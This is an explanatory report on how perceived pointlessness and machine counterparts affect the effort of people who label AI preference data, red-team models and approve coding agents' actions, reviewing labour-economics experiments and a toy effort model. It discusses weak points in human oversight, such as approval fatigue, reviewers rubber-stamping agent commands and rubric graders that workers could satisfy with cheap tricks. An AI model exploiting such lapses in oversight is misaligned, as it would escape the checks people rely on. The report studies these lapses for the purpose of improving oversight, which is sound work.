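# How doubts about meaning affect the effort of people who train and oversee AI

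## What is human feedback and oversight work, and what do effort and meaning mean in it?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on people to compare a model's answers, write the criteria for grading it, try to make it misbehave before release, and approve or stop its actions once it is in use. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes a record of tests, called a system card, with its models. In the 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it states that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

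Much of this work shows little about how hard the person tried. A click on "answer A is better" looks the same whether the person read for five minutes or five seconds. The quality of the judgments therefore depends partly on effort, which is what a worker puts in beyond the minimum. Effort may fall when the task seems pointless. It may also change when the worker deals with a machine counterpart, which here means a robot or AI system that works beside people, grades them, or produces what they judge.

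### Three kinds of work

Comparing two chatbot answers is the simplest job to describe. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected such comparisons. A worker reads a conversation and two candidate replies, then picks one of six options ranging from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marks neither reply as valid. The worker also writes a justification of 10 to 50 words. Workers may search the web but may not use language models. Three to five people judge each item independently. The team then keeps the three judgments that agree most, and drops the item if even those differ widely. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, producing about 40,000 comparisons. Conversations averaged about 2,600 characters and replies about 1,700, so a conscientious worker reads about a thousand words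 to choose one option and write a sentence or two.

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave in order to find its faults. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave panels of experts and non-experts an early version of the model without its usual safeguards. The panels tested how much it could help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon, and scored the help and the feasibility of the resulting scenarios on a standard scale. Two chemists on the panels judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a score of 0. The scores alone do not show whether the third chemist prompted less skilfully, picked a harder scenario or had higher standards.

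Not every red-teamer is a specialist. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by whether participants wrote the prompts or evaluated the outputs, by their expertise (from crowdworkers to professional red-teamers), and by size (from under 100 people to over 1,000). The work can also be unpleasant. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points out that red-teamers have to simulate harmful content as well as look at it.

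The third job is approving an AI agent's actions, a form of human oversight. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Suppose a developer asks Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to fix a bug, and the agent proposes deleting a folder. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original default setting, in which the command appears on the screen and the developer approves or denies it. The next request comes a few moments later. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that follows as people keep approving requests.

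That setting is no longer the default for most individual and team subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check has reviewed each action in new sessions since August 2026. Manual approval returns when the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Human oversight involves more than answering these prompts. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also set limits beforehand, followed the agent as it worked, and reviewed the result afterwards.

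### How a few judgments train a model

A record of which of two answers a person judged better is a preference label. Developers use many such labels to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. In the usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

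P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, using questions and answers that no labeler has seen. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model scores answers in place of the labelers, and it can reproduce their mistakes.

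A single score doesn't show why an answer received it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) presents rubrics as a remedy. A rubric is a written list of criteria for one or more tasks. An AI grader marks each criterion, and a weighted sum of the marks becomes the reward. In the simplest version, described in *RubricArmor* (2026), every criterion counts equally and the reward is the share of criteria the answer meets, so an answer that meets 28 of 30 earns 0.93.

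Criteria that an expert writes once in a rubric can be used to grade many AI responses. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, trained a small language model on about 900 prompts for which experts had written 10 to 40 criteria each, and an AI system did all the grading during training. In a single training run, the share of criteria the model met on held-out prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. In a companion experiment on office tasks, the model made 16 attempts at every prompt, so an AI applied each expert-written criterion 16 times. In *Autorubric* (2026), AI grading for a 50-step training run on about 320 prompts cost about $12.

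The effects of careless criteria multiply just as easily. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a rubric that required a poem to "avoid alliteration", which the AI grader interpreted as ruling out the words "his heart". To guard against this, their rubric writers grade a reference answer by hand and check that the AI grader agrees. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and check that the grader's verdict flips too. This is slow, and a writer in a hurry could easily skip the second check.

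### What task meaning is

Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, count work as meaningful to the extent that someone recognises it or it has some point, and this report uses their definition. Both conditions are deliberately modest. Work has recognition if another person acknowledges it when it is finished, even without praise or money. It has purpose if workers can connect it, even loosely, to some objective, whether or not they care about that objective. For example, a labeler's work has purpose if she knows that her comparisons will train a chatbot, even if she sees no need for another one.

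Red-teaming has a very clear purpose, but the red-teamers in *Organization Matters* (2025) consistently reported that their institutions did not acknowledge the psychological toll of the work.

The meaning of a task also differs from the meaning of a job. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) treat task meaning as the significance, purpose or value a person sees in one particular activity, and job meaning as a broad assessment of whether one's work satisfies the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. A physician may find medicine deeply meaningful and still think the fortieth rubric criterion of the evening is a waste of time, while someone with a dull and insecure job can see the point of a particular item. Job satisfaction surveys therefore reveal little about how carefully someone produces a given label.

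### How researchers measure effort

Nobody can observe effort directly, so researchers record one or more of its traces:

- Uptake: whether people accept the task at all, or the lowest pay at which they will do it.
- Amount: how many items they finish before they stop.
- Accuracy, often measured with check items, which are tasks with known answers mixed in among the rest.
- Time spent on each item.
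- Signs of inattention. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use remembered facts about them, discarded 151 of 972 comparisons because they were incomplete, the participant had failed an attention check, or the behaviour was abnormal in some other way.
- Voluntary extras. Nikolova and colleagues asked people who had just rated three advertising slogans to offer one of their own.

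These measures don't always move together, and sometimes they move in opposite directions. Time is the most misleading, because a fast answer may come from a careless worker or from an easy choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response time as a signal of preference strength. Accuracy depends on difficulty as well as effort. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time, and the unreliable choices were those they had first marked as "slightly better". Much of that inconsistency probably comes from near-ties, and more effort would not remove it.

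Selection causes a different problem. If a pointless task drives away the people who care least, those who remain may be more careful on average than the original group. Average accuracy can then hold steady or even improve while fewer people take up the task and less work gets done.

Effort can also shift to work that nobody is measuring. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed review its approval requests less closely. Judging them only by how they handle those requests may therefore underestimate their effort. High approval rates don't necessarily show a lack of effort either. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably safe, and a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The same users reject 39% of the agent's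 plans, which is more informative, though the comparison is loose because a plan offers more to disagree with than a single command.

### A small model of effort

A toy model helps to keep the influences on effort apart. It is an illustration made for that purpose, and nobody has fitted it to data. A worker chooses a level of effort e to maximise

(w k + v p) e − e²/2

Here w is the pay at stake for good work, k is the chance that someone checks its quality, v is how much the worker cares about the result, and p is the chance, as the worker sees it, that anyone will use the work. The term e²/2 is the burden of effort e, and each further unit of effort is more tiresome than the last. One more unit brings a benefit of w k + v p and adds a burden of e, so the worker does best by stopping where the two are equal, at e = w k + v p. The worker's net gain is then e²/2, leaving aside any flat fee.

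With w and v both set to 1, the model gives these values:

| Situation | k | p | Best effort | Net gain to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some checking, some hope of use | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worker expects nobody to use the work | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| No use, but a check on every item | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No use and no checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows that checks can replace meaning as a reason for effort. A worker who sees no point in the labels works as hard as before if someone checks all of them and pay depends on the result. The fourth row matters for experiments, because people who are told that their work will be thrown away may conclude that nobody will use it or check it. Both p and k then fall, and an experimenter who attributes the whole drop in effort to lost meaning overstates the effect of meaning.

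When p falls to zero in the second row, effort halves but the net gain (last column) drops by three quarters. Where people are free to leave, a loss of meaning could therefore show up in how many people take on the work before it shows up in the quality of the work.

The model leaves out a lot. It has only one kind of effort, but real workers can be careful with whatever is checked and neglect the rest. It also omits tiredness, which would make the cost of effort steeper. A developer on the sixtieth approval prompt may click without reading just because they are tired, even if p and v haven't changed. The terms may also not be independent. Ariely and colleagues suggest that the effect of monitoring on motivation depends on how it is framed, so a badly framed increase in k could reduce v.

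A machine counterpart could enter the model in several ways:

- An AI grader that scores every item raises k, if workers believe it can tell good work from bad.
- If workers find cheap tricks that satisfy the grader, w stops rewarding real care.
- A grader that takes the place of a human reader removes recognition, which may lower v even as k rises.
- A reward model that ranks the answers before the annotator sees them, as in *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), may lower p by making the human label look redundant.
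- An AI system that drafts a rubric for experts to refine, as in *Xpertbench* (2026), reduces the cost of a passable result, and perhaps the perceived need to improve on it.
- An automated check behind a human approver may lower p through social loafing, which means putting less into a shared task than one would put in alone.
- AI authorship of the material under review could push v or p either way: Nikolova and colleagues argue that reviewers may see themselves as necessary quality control or as people who merely sign off a machine's work.

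## Do people do less when a task seems pointless?

In most experiments, people do less when a task seems pointless, at least over an hour or two. The size of the effect varies widely, and it averaged about zero in one large sample of German adults.

The best-known evidence comes from Ariely and colleagues, who paid students for tedious work, cut the rate after every item, and let each student decide when to stop. The pay at that point gives an estimate of the student's reservation wage, the lowest pay they will accept for the work. If people dislike pointless work, they should want more money for it and so stop sooner.

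### Letter sheets and Lego figures

In the first experiment, 104 MIT students searched sheets of random-looking letters for ten places where the letter s appeared twice in a row. They earned 55 cents for the first sheet and 5 cents less for each sheet after that, and could stop whenever they chose. Each student worked alone and was randomly assigned to one of three groups. In the acknowledged group, students wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked each one over and filed it in a folder. In the ignored group, the sheets had no names, and the experimenter added them to a tall stack without looking. In the shredded group, the experimenter put them straight through a shredder.

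| Group | Students | Average sheets finished | Average reservation wage | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | 35 | 9.03 | 14.85¢ | $3.01 |
| Ignored | 35 | 6.77 | 26.14¢ | $2.60 |
| Shredded | 34 | 6.34 | 28.29¢ | $2.42 |

The sheet counts and the reservation wages express the same result in different units. Sheet number n paid 60 − 5n cents, so a student who stopped after nine sheets had a reservation wage of about 15 cents. The choice of unit affects how large the effect looks. Ignoring the work raised the reservation wage by 76% but cut the number of sheets by only 25%, and the second figure measures how much less work an employer gets. But nearly half of the acknowledged group continued until the pay reached zero. The experiment couldn't measure their willingness to work beyond that point, so the true gap may be wider.

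Nobody looked at the ignored or shredded sheets, so students in those groups could have handed in unfinished pages and collected the money. Cheating like this might have reversed the order of the results. The researchers found no cheating when they examined the ignored sheets afterwards, but they could not check the shredded ones.

In the second experiment, 40 male Harvard undergraduates built identical Lego figures of 40 pieces each. The first figure took about ten minutes and paid $2.00, and each further one paid 11 cents less, down to a minimum of 2 cents. For 20 of the students, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the other 20, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next, then handed back the same pieces. The researchers called this the Sisyphus condition, after the man in Greek myth who must roll the same boulder uphill forever. Both groups could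 see a running count of how many figures they had built.

Men who kept their figures built 10.6 on average and earned $14.40, while men in the Sisyphus group built 7.2 and earned $11.52. The median man stopped when the pay per figure had fallen to $1.01 in the first group and $1.40 in the second. When Ariely and colleagues paid other people to guess the result, most got the direction right but expected about half the gap.

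Skill also predicted output better when the figures were left intact. A fast builder spends less time earning each dollar, so he should keep going longer. Among the men whose figures were left intact, the correlation between speed and number built was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. In the Sisyphus group it was 0.25. This relationship is partly circular, because people speed up as they build more. Ariely and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the time each man took to build his first figure. The correlation was then 0.45 in the first group and −0.27 in the Sisyphus group.

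The men in the Sisyphus group may have become disenchanted and stopped weighing time against money. If so, an employer who makes work look pointless loses the most output from the quickest workers. But 20 men per group are too few to establish this. A rough 95% interval for the 0.45 correlation runs from about 0 to 0.75.

The Sisyphus treatment may also have done more than make the task seem pointless. Watching someone dismantle your work is a little insulting, and Ariely and colleagues point out that ordering a person to work for no reason can look like a show of power. Some of the men may have quit because they felt slighted, not because they saw no purpose in the task.

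### Is destroying work worse than ignoring it?

Only the letter-sheet experiment directly compares ignoring people's work with shredding it. Students whose sheets were put on a stack without acknowledgment finished an average of 2.26 fewer sheets than students whose work was acknowledged, and those whose sheets were shredded finished another 0.43 fewer. Ignoring the work therefore reduced output by about five sixths as much as shredding it did. The difference between ignoring and shredding was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but with about 35 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

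The acknowledged condition combined a name on the sheet, a person who looked at it, and a folder to keep it in, and any of these might explain the result. The check didn't affect pay, so students probably weren't worried about losing money, but they may still have cared what the experimenter thought of them. The ignored group is more relevant to feedback workers. A labeler whose submissions go into a database without any response is in much the same position as a student whose sheets were put on a stack unread.

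### Later tests with students

*The role of task meaning on output in groups* (Bäker and Mechtel, 2018) replicated the basic result with students but found a smaller effect. *Work Meaning and Labor Supply* (Kesternich, Schumacher and colleagues, 2020) puts the drop in the reservation wage at 14% in the replication, compared with 28% to 48% in the two original experiments. When Bäker and Mechtel had some students work in the presence of a peer, the effect vanished. Ariely's students all worked alone, like someone who labels data alone at home, so the original experiments may have used the setting in which pointlessness reduces effort most.

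A larger experiment, reported in *Knowing that You Matter, Matters!* (2014), measured output over a fixed period. Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang hired 413 students through a survey research center in Hangzhou, China, to type survey answers into a database for a single two-hour session. Each student earned a flat 50 yuan, about $8. Slacking was easy because the research assistant left the room and the students could browse the internet.

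In half of the sessions, students heard at the start that researchers needed the data to begin their analysis. In the others, the assistant said that the data had already been typed in but one researcher insisted on having it done again. The assistant's manner made it plain that she thought this was silly. Some students in each condition also received 1 yuan for every completed survey. Others competed for a smiley button, which the assistant gave in front of the group to whoever had entered the most. The table shows the average number of survey questions entered.

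| | Flat pay only | Plus 1 yuan per survey | Plus a smiley button for the top worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low meaning | 1,598 | 1,736 | 1,889 |
| High meaning | 1,844 | 1,941 | 1,853 |

With flat pay, meaning raised output by 15.4%. When meaning was low, the payment per survey raised output by 8.6% and the button raised it by 18.2%. Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that meaning outperformed money, but that depends on the size of the bonus. A typical student finished about 11 surveys, so the bonus came to roughly 11 yuan on top of 50, and a larger one might well have raised output more than meaning did.

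The button raised output a lot when the work seemed useless but had no effect when the work seemed useful. Payment per survey raised output still further, so the students hadn't simply reached their limit. Kosfeld and colleagues suggest that meaning and recognition both motivate people by improving how they look to themselves and to others, so a person who has one gains little from the other. A simpler explanation would be that people take a prize as a sign that somebody cares about the work after all. Either way, the result fits a definition of task meaning that includes recognition.

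However, the assistant's attitude was part of the treatment. A bored supervisor who rolls her eyes at an assignment signals that people can take it easy, so the 15% includes the effect of that signal as well as the effect of the information.

### A sample of ordinary adults

Students at selective universities are an unusual group to draw conclusions about work from. Kesternich and colleagues instead recruited 711 people from a long-running German survey that covers both the general population and people registered as unemployed. They offered a real job typing up scanned documents at home for an hour. They used two descriptions of the job, both true. One was that the documents would be available for future medical research, and the other was that they were for a public institution and that nobody was likely to use them again.

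To find the reservation wage, the researchers asked each person to name the lowest hourly pay they would accept, between 9 and 35 euros. A computer then drew a random wage in that range. The person got the job, at the drawn wage, only if that wage was at least as high as their figure. People did best to answer truthfully, because their figure decided only whether they got the job, not what it paid. For example, someone who would work for 16 euros but asks for 20 misses out if the draw is 18, and if they ask for 12, they may end up working for 13.

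The average was 17.85 euros for the low-meaning job and 17.93 for the high-meaning one. This is a fairly informative null result. Given the spread of the answers, a rough calculation rules out a reduction of more than about 6 or 7% among the 551 people who named a wage, which is well below the 14% in the replication with students. (The other 160 wouldn't do the job even for 35 euros.)

The effect varied between people. More than nine months before the experiment, the survey had asked respondents how important it was to them to contribute to society through their work. The 181 participants who had answered "very important" asked for 17.7% less pay when the job was meaningful. The rest showed no significant effect. Unemployed participants instead asked for 14% more to do the meaningful job.

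Once they had the job, unemployed people also typed 55% more in the high-meaning condition, about 5,250 correct characters against 3,380 in the low-meaning one. Employed people typed about 6,000 in both. Kesternich and colleagues offer two explanations for the combination of higher wage demands and harder work. People who create something valuable may feel entitled to a share of that value, or they may assume that an important job requires more effort and ask for more pay to match. The simple effort model includes neither possibility, since it assumes more meaning can only make a job more attractive.

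These subgroup results are shaky, and less reliable than the null average effect. Only 120 participants were unemployed, only 51 of them did any typing, and the simple comparisons of averages reach their reported significance levels only on one-sided tests.

Students in Hangzhou responded and employed Germans didn't, although the two experiments used similar descriptions. The treatment may have been too mild for the Germans, who read theirs on a screen, with no sceptical assistant and no shredder. Another possible explanation is that most adults don't care very much about meaning. In the German survey, contributing to society ranked seventh out of nine features of a job, far behind security and fair pay. Kesternich and colleagues also cite a representative American survey in which people would give up just 3.9% of their wages to have frequent rather than occasional opportunities to contribute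 to society. *Work meaning and fair wages*, a survey experiment with representative Dutch and German samples, likewise found that only a minority would sacrifice any pay for meaning.

Chandler and Kapelner also found no significant effect on reservation wages among the online workers in their labeling experiment, which suggests the German result is not a fluke.

No pooled estimate settles whether people do less when a task seems pointless. *The Economics of Meaningful Work* (Hendriks and Cnossen, 2026) is a scoping review of 43 articles. Scoping reviews map what a field has studied and do not normally average the effects into one number. Its search was also limited to top-quartile economics journals, which may favour striking results. A meta-analysis of meaningful *jobs*, which the trade association WorldatWork describes in *Meaningful Work Translates to Better Well-Being and Performance*,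 links meaning to engagement, commitment and job satisfaction. But most of the underlying studies measured everything at one point in time, so satisfied people may just be more inclined to call their jobs meaningful.

### Does the effect last for weeks?

Almost all of these experiments were over within a few hours. Nikolova and colleagues conclude from the existing experiments that even such brief treatments can change how people see a task, but this doesn't show how long the change lasts.

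The best evidence on duration comes from university fundraising call centers. In *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance*, Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2007) had some callers meet a person who had benefited from the donations. Others read a letter from the beneficiary and discussed it, and a third group had no contact. A month later, the callers who had met the beneficiary were spending 142% more time on the phone than before and raising 171% more money. Neither of the other groups improved significantly.

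Those effects are very large for one short meeting, about ten times what Kosfeld and colleagues found, so some caution is warranted. A few generous donors can greatly increase a caller's monthly total. Phone time depends less on luck, and it also more than doubled.

Another study of callers at a public university, by Grant alone, found the same pattern. Callers who learned how their work helped others then won significantly more pledges and more money per week, while the comparison group did not change significantly. The study had only about 22 callers in each group and did not assign them at random, so the groups could have differed from the start.

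The letter result is a problem for anyone who wants an inexpensive way to apply this research. The letter gave callers the same kind of information about their impact as the meeting did, but it had no measurable effect. In Hangzhou a couple of sentences changed output, but only for the next two hours. Perhaps the effect of information fades while that of a personal encounter lasts. Or perhaps the meeting worked through gratitude or a sense of obligation to a particular person, which has little to do with whether the task seemed to have a point.

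Grant's experiments also differ from the shredder experiment in that they add meaning to a job that already had some, rather than taking it away. They do not follow people through weeks of work that seems useless. Over that time, people might get used to pointless work and recover their pace, or they might slow down further. *When the Meaning of Work Has Disappeared* (Chadi, Jeworrek and Mertins, 2017) comes closest to testing this. After a project was unexpectedly cancelled, the researchers told some workers that a job they had already finished was useless. Those workers then put less effort into the next job, so the discouragement can at least carry over from one task to another.

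### Less work or worse work?

Nearly all the effects so far concern how much people did or how much they wanted to be paid. Kosfeld and colleagues did count mistakes, and found no systematic difference between the conditions. But two thirds of their students got less than 1% of entries wrong, and 97% got less than 5% wrong, so the experiment had very little room to detect carelessness.

The tasks also make these results harder to apply to people who train and oversee AI. Every letter sheet contained exactly ten pairs to find, each Lego figure fitted together in only one way, and the survey answers could be copied from the page. A bored worker on such a task can slow down or leave. Someone comparing two long chatbot answers can also skim them, pick one, and submit just as many judgments as before.

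## What happens when the seemingly pointless task is labeling?

Labelers put somewhat less effort into work that seems pointless. In the largest experiment on the question, online workers produced more labels when they thought the labels would help cancer research, and sloppier ones when they knew the employer would throw them away. But the sloppiness may have come more from the fact that nobody would check the labels than from the work seeming pointless. Labelers who care about the result may also lean toward one answer.

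### Marking cells for ten cents

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2013) hired 2,471 workers, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Their job was to click as close as possible to the center of each of the 90 cells in an image, which took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the next 9, and so on down to 2 cents, and workers could continue at that rate for as long as they wanted. The falling pay copies the design of the Lego experiment.

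Before starting, workers had to watch an unpaid three-minute video, which they could not skip, and pass a quiz. What they learned about the work depended on their randomly assigned group:

- In the purpose group, the video thanked the workers and explained that researchers had more images than they could label. It called the cells tumor cells.
- In the no-context group, the video gave no reason for the work and called the cells "objects of interest".
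- The discarded group saw the same video as the no-context group. They also read a warning that nobody would record their labels, and could leave at that point. After every image, a notice repeated that none of their points would be saved because "we are testing our system", but that they would still get paid.

| | Purpose | No context | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 845 | 798 | 828 |
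| Finished at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Finished five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within 5 pixels of the center | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Cells marked within 2 pixels of the center | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Rating of the task as meaningful (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

Knowing the task's purpose led workers to label more images. Counting people who never finished an image as zero, the purpose group labeled about 5.7 images each, 23% more than the no-context group's 4.7 on the same pay scale. The discarded group averaged 4.3. Smaller shares of its workers started the task (p = 0.057) and finished five images, but neither difference was statistically significant.

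Accuracy followed nearly the opposite pattern. Chandler and Kapelner's main measure is the share of cells marked within two pixels of the center. They estimate that discarding the work lowered this share by 7.2 percentage points, while purpose raised it by an insignificant 0.7.

These estimates give every image equal weight, so a person who labeled thirty images counts thirty times as much as a person who labeled one. The drop is only 3.7 points in the table, which gives every worker equal weight. Purpose is associated with a gain of 2.5 points there, and a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that this is also statistically significant. The 7-point figure better describes the dataset an employer would end up with, while the 3.7-point figure is closer to how a typical worker responded. The difference suggests that the sloppiest workers in the discarded group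 were those who labeled a lot of images.

The 7-point drop also sounds worse than it was. At the looser standard of five pixels, the discarded group still marked 88% of the cells, so they mostly found the cells but clicked less carefully. The measure ignores clicks on things that are not cells, so it cannot detect over-reporting.

Chandler and Kapelner had expected Indian workers to care less about meaning because more of them depended on Mechanical Turk as their main source of income. But the effects of the treatments did not differ detectably between the two countries.

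### Pointless, or just unchecked?

The last row of the table casts doubt on the idea that lost meaning caused the sloppiness. Workers who finished rated whether the task seemed a lot more meaningful than the average Mechanical Turk job. The discarded group's average was 0.1 below the no-context group's, and the difference was not significant. A rough 95% interval rules out a drop of more than about a quarter of a point, whereas giving workers a purpose raised the rating by 0.8. Chandler and Kapelner accept that discarding the labels may not have had the effect they intended. Workers may have thought that testing a system was purpose enough. The no-context task may also have been a poor baseline, since some workers supplied their own purpose. One wrote that they had assumed the objects were cells and found that "kind of interesting".

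If the work did not feel more pointless, something else must have made people careless. Chandler and Kapelner point out that workers who know nobody will check have no incentive to click accurately. The quiz had warned all three groups that the employer might reject inaccurate work, which on Mechanical Turk normally means no pay. Only the discarded group then read, after every image, that they would be paid even though nothing was being saved.

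The effort model from the first section shows why the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Discarding the labels lowers both k, the chance of a check, and p, the chance that anyone uses the work, so

fall in effort = w × (fall in k) + v × (fall in p)

The experiment measures the left-hand side of the equation, but both terms on the right are unknown. With the numbers used in the first section, losing the checks alone would halve effort, just as losing the labels' use does. Hiring more workers for the same three groups would not reveal either term. The researchers would have needed different groups, such as one that knew a computer would score their labels and set their pay before deleting everything. Another group could have worked for cancer researchers who could not check the labels.

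Missing checks might also explain why the discarded group produced almost as many images as the no-context group. When nobody checks the images, workers can take less care for the same pay. This could attract them while the pointlessness puts them off, leaving the total about the same. Average earnings were $1.49 an hour in the discarded group and $1.41 in the no-context group, which fits this explanation, but that difference was not significant either.

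Neither explanation accounts for how carefully people still worked. The model predicts no effort when k and p are both zero, yet these workers still marked most of the cells. The software secretly barred anyone who found fewer than 20% of the cells on three images, but this happened rarely, and no more often in one group than another. Habit or pride may have kept people working properly, or they may not have believed the promise of payment.

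A more recent experiment gives some support to the idea that checks matter when pay depends on them. In *Influence of deliverable evaluation feedback and additional reward on worker's motivation* (Hijikata, 2025), 645 workers on a Japanese platform were asked to tell apart two similar flowers in two rounds of twenty images. Seeing their first-round score made the better workers more likely to continue but did not make anyone more accurate. Extra pay for a good score made the weaker workers much more accurate, but it also made many of them quit, so the improvement may partly reflect who stayed.

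Chandler and Kapelner's study has the same problem. More than a quarter of the discarded group never finished an image, so nobody knows how accurate those people would have been. Chandler and Kapelner presume that these people would have been less accurate than the rest. If so, the true fall in accuracy is larger than the measured one.

The warning seems to have driven away about 5% of the workers who would otherwise have finished an image. The true fall per worker would be between 1.7 points, if all of those people would have been perfect, and 6.8 points, if they would all have missed every cell, compared with the 3.7 points measured. So the dropouts make the size of the effect uncertain, but they cannot explain all of it, provided the warning did not also attract workers.

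### Purpose without discarded labels

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing checks by varying the purpose of the work without telling workers that their labels will be discarded. Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011) did this on Mechanical Turk in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, and also varied the pay. Workers did better work when they were helping a non-profit organisation that fights malaria, but higher pay did not improve quality. In the effort model, w is the pay that depends on doing good work, so raising the pay per task barely changes w if bad work is paid the same.

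Rogstadius and colleagues also found that purpose and pay reinforced each other, contrary to the common worry that money crowds out the wish to help. In the Hangzhou typing experiment, by contrast, a prize for the top worker added nothing once the work seemed useful.

Their result on quality seems to conflict with the insignificant difference of 0.7 points that Chandler and Kapelner found. The conflict is smaller if each worker counts equally, because accuracy then rises in both experiments as the task is given more purpose.

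Toyoda, Lucas and Gratch (2020), in *The Effects of Autonomy and Task meaning in Algorithmic Management of Crowdwork*, went further by giving all their workers feedback on their accuracy. They analysed data from 555 American workers on Mechanical Turk who counted infected and uninfected blood cells in real microscope images. Each worker had to complete 25 images for $5 and could continue to 100 for a total of $8. They told half the workers that the cells might carry malaria parasites, that the disease kills a million people a year, and that accurate counts are essential for diagnosis. The other half counted "target objects" and "non-target objects".

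An AI agent compared each worker's counts with the correct ones but presented the result as a comparison with other workers. For half of the people in each group, the agent was a supervisor that told them what they "must" do, while for the rest it was a support agent that offered much the same feedback as something they "may wish to use".

Toyoda and colleagues measured engagement as the correlation, across the 25 images, between a worker's total cell count for each image and the true total. A score of 1 means the worker's totals rose and fell exactly in step with the true ones. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the worker's counting errors as a share of all the cells in the image.

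| | Engagement | Accuracy | Average error in infected cells per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, support agent | 0.767 | 0.853 | 1.23 |
| Purpose, supervisor | 0.701 | 0.812 | 2.97 |
| No context, support agent | 0.691 | 0.838 | 1.08 |
| No context, supervisor | 0.783 | 0.860 | 1.59 |

Knowing the purpose of the task raised engagement among workers with the support agent and lowered it among those with the supervisor, and both differences were significant. Averaged over the two agents, it made almost no difference (0.73 against 0.74). Workers with a support agent also spent longer on each image if they knew the purpose, 57 seconds against 49. But knowing the purpose had no detectable effect on how many extra images people did. Workers in all four groups reported similar motivation and effort, though they rated themselves so highly that any difference may have been undetectable.

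Toyoda and colleagues explain the reversal with self-determination theory, in which people work best at something they value when they feel free to do it their own way. Someone who wants to help fight malaria may resent orders from a machine, while someone with no reason to care may need them. This explanation is plausible and resembles Ariely and colleagues' suggestion that badly framed monitoring can undermine motivation.

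However, this evidence comes from one experiment, and the interaction for accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.041). The engagement measure is also quite limited because it uses the *total* number of cells. A worker who counted every cell carefully but never attempted the harder task of telling infected cells from healthy ones would get a perfect score.

### When purpose changes the answers

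Knowing the purpose of the task made workers lean further toward overcounting infected cells. For every image, Toyoda and colleagues gave a worker +1 for reporting too many infected cells, −1 for too few and 0 for the right number. They then averaged these scores to measure response bias, a consistent lean toward one kind of answer. The average was 0.125 among workers who knew about malaria and 0.054 among those who did not (p = 0.001). The difference is equivalent to turning about two correct counts in every 25 images into overcounts. The scores measure only the direction of mistakes, not how many extra cells workers reported.

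Part of any positive score may come from carelessness, because some of the images contained no infected cells and the only possible mistake on those is to report too many. But carelessness probably doesn't explain all of it, since purpose reduced engagement only under the supervisor, while its effect on bias did not differ significantly between the agents. The wording may also have mattered. "Infected with malaria parasites" gives people a different idea of what to look for than "target objects", even if they don't care about the outcome.

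A conscientious worker could also over-report on purpose. Suppose she thinks a cell has probability q of being infected, that missing an infected cell does harm M, and that a false alarm does harm F. Marking the cell as infected risks a false alarm, with expected harm (1 − q)F. Leaving it unmarked risks a miss, with expected harm qM. She does less expected harm by marking it whenever

q > F / (F + M)

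If missing an infected cell seems as bad as marking a healthy one, she marks cells that are more likely infected than not. If a miss seems nine times as bad, she marks any cell with more than a 10% chance of being infected. That may be sensible when a doctor will look again at every marked cell. It's a problem if the employer wants to know which cells are infected, and she was told about deaths from malaria but not which mistake was worse.

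False alarms do the most damage when the thing people are looking for is rare. The average image had 64 healthy cells and fewer than 3 infected ones. If a worker marks every infected cell but also 1% of the healthy ones, about one in five of the cells she marks will be healthy. The same problem arises when someone searches mostly harmless chatbot answers for a few dangerous ones.

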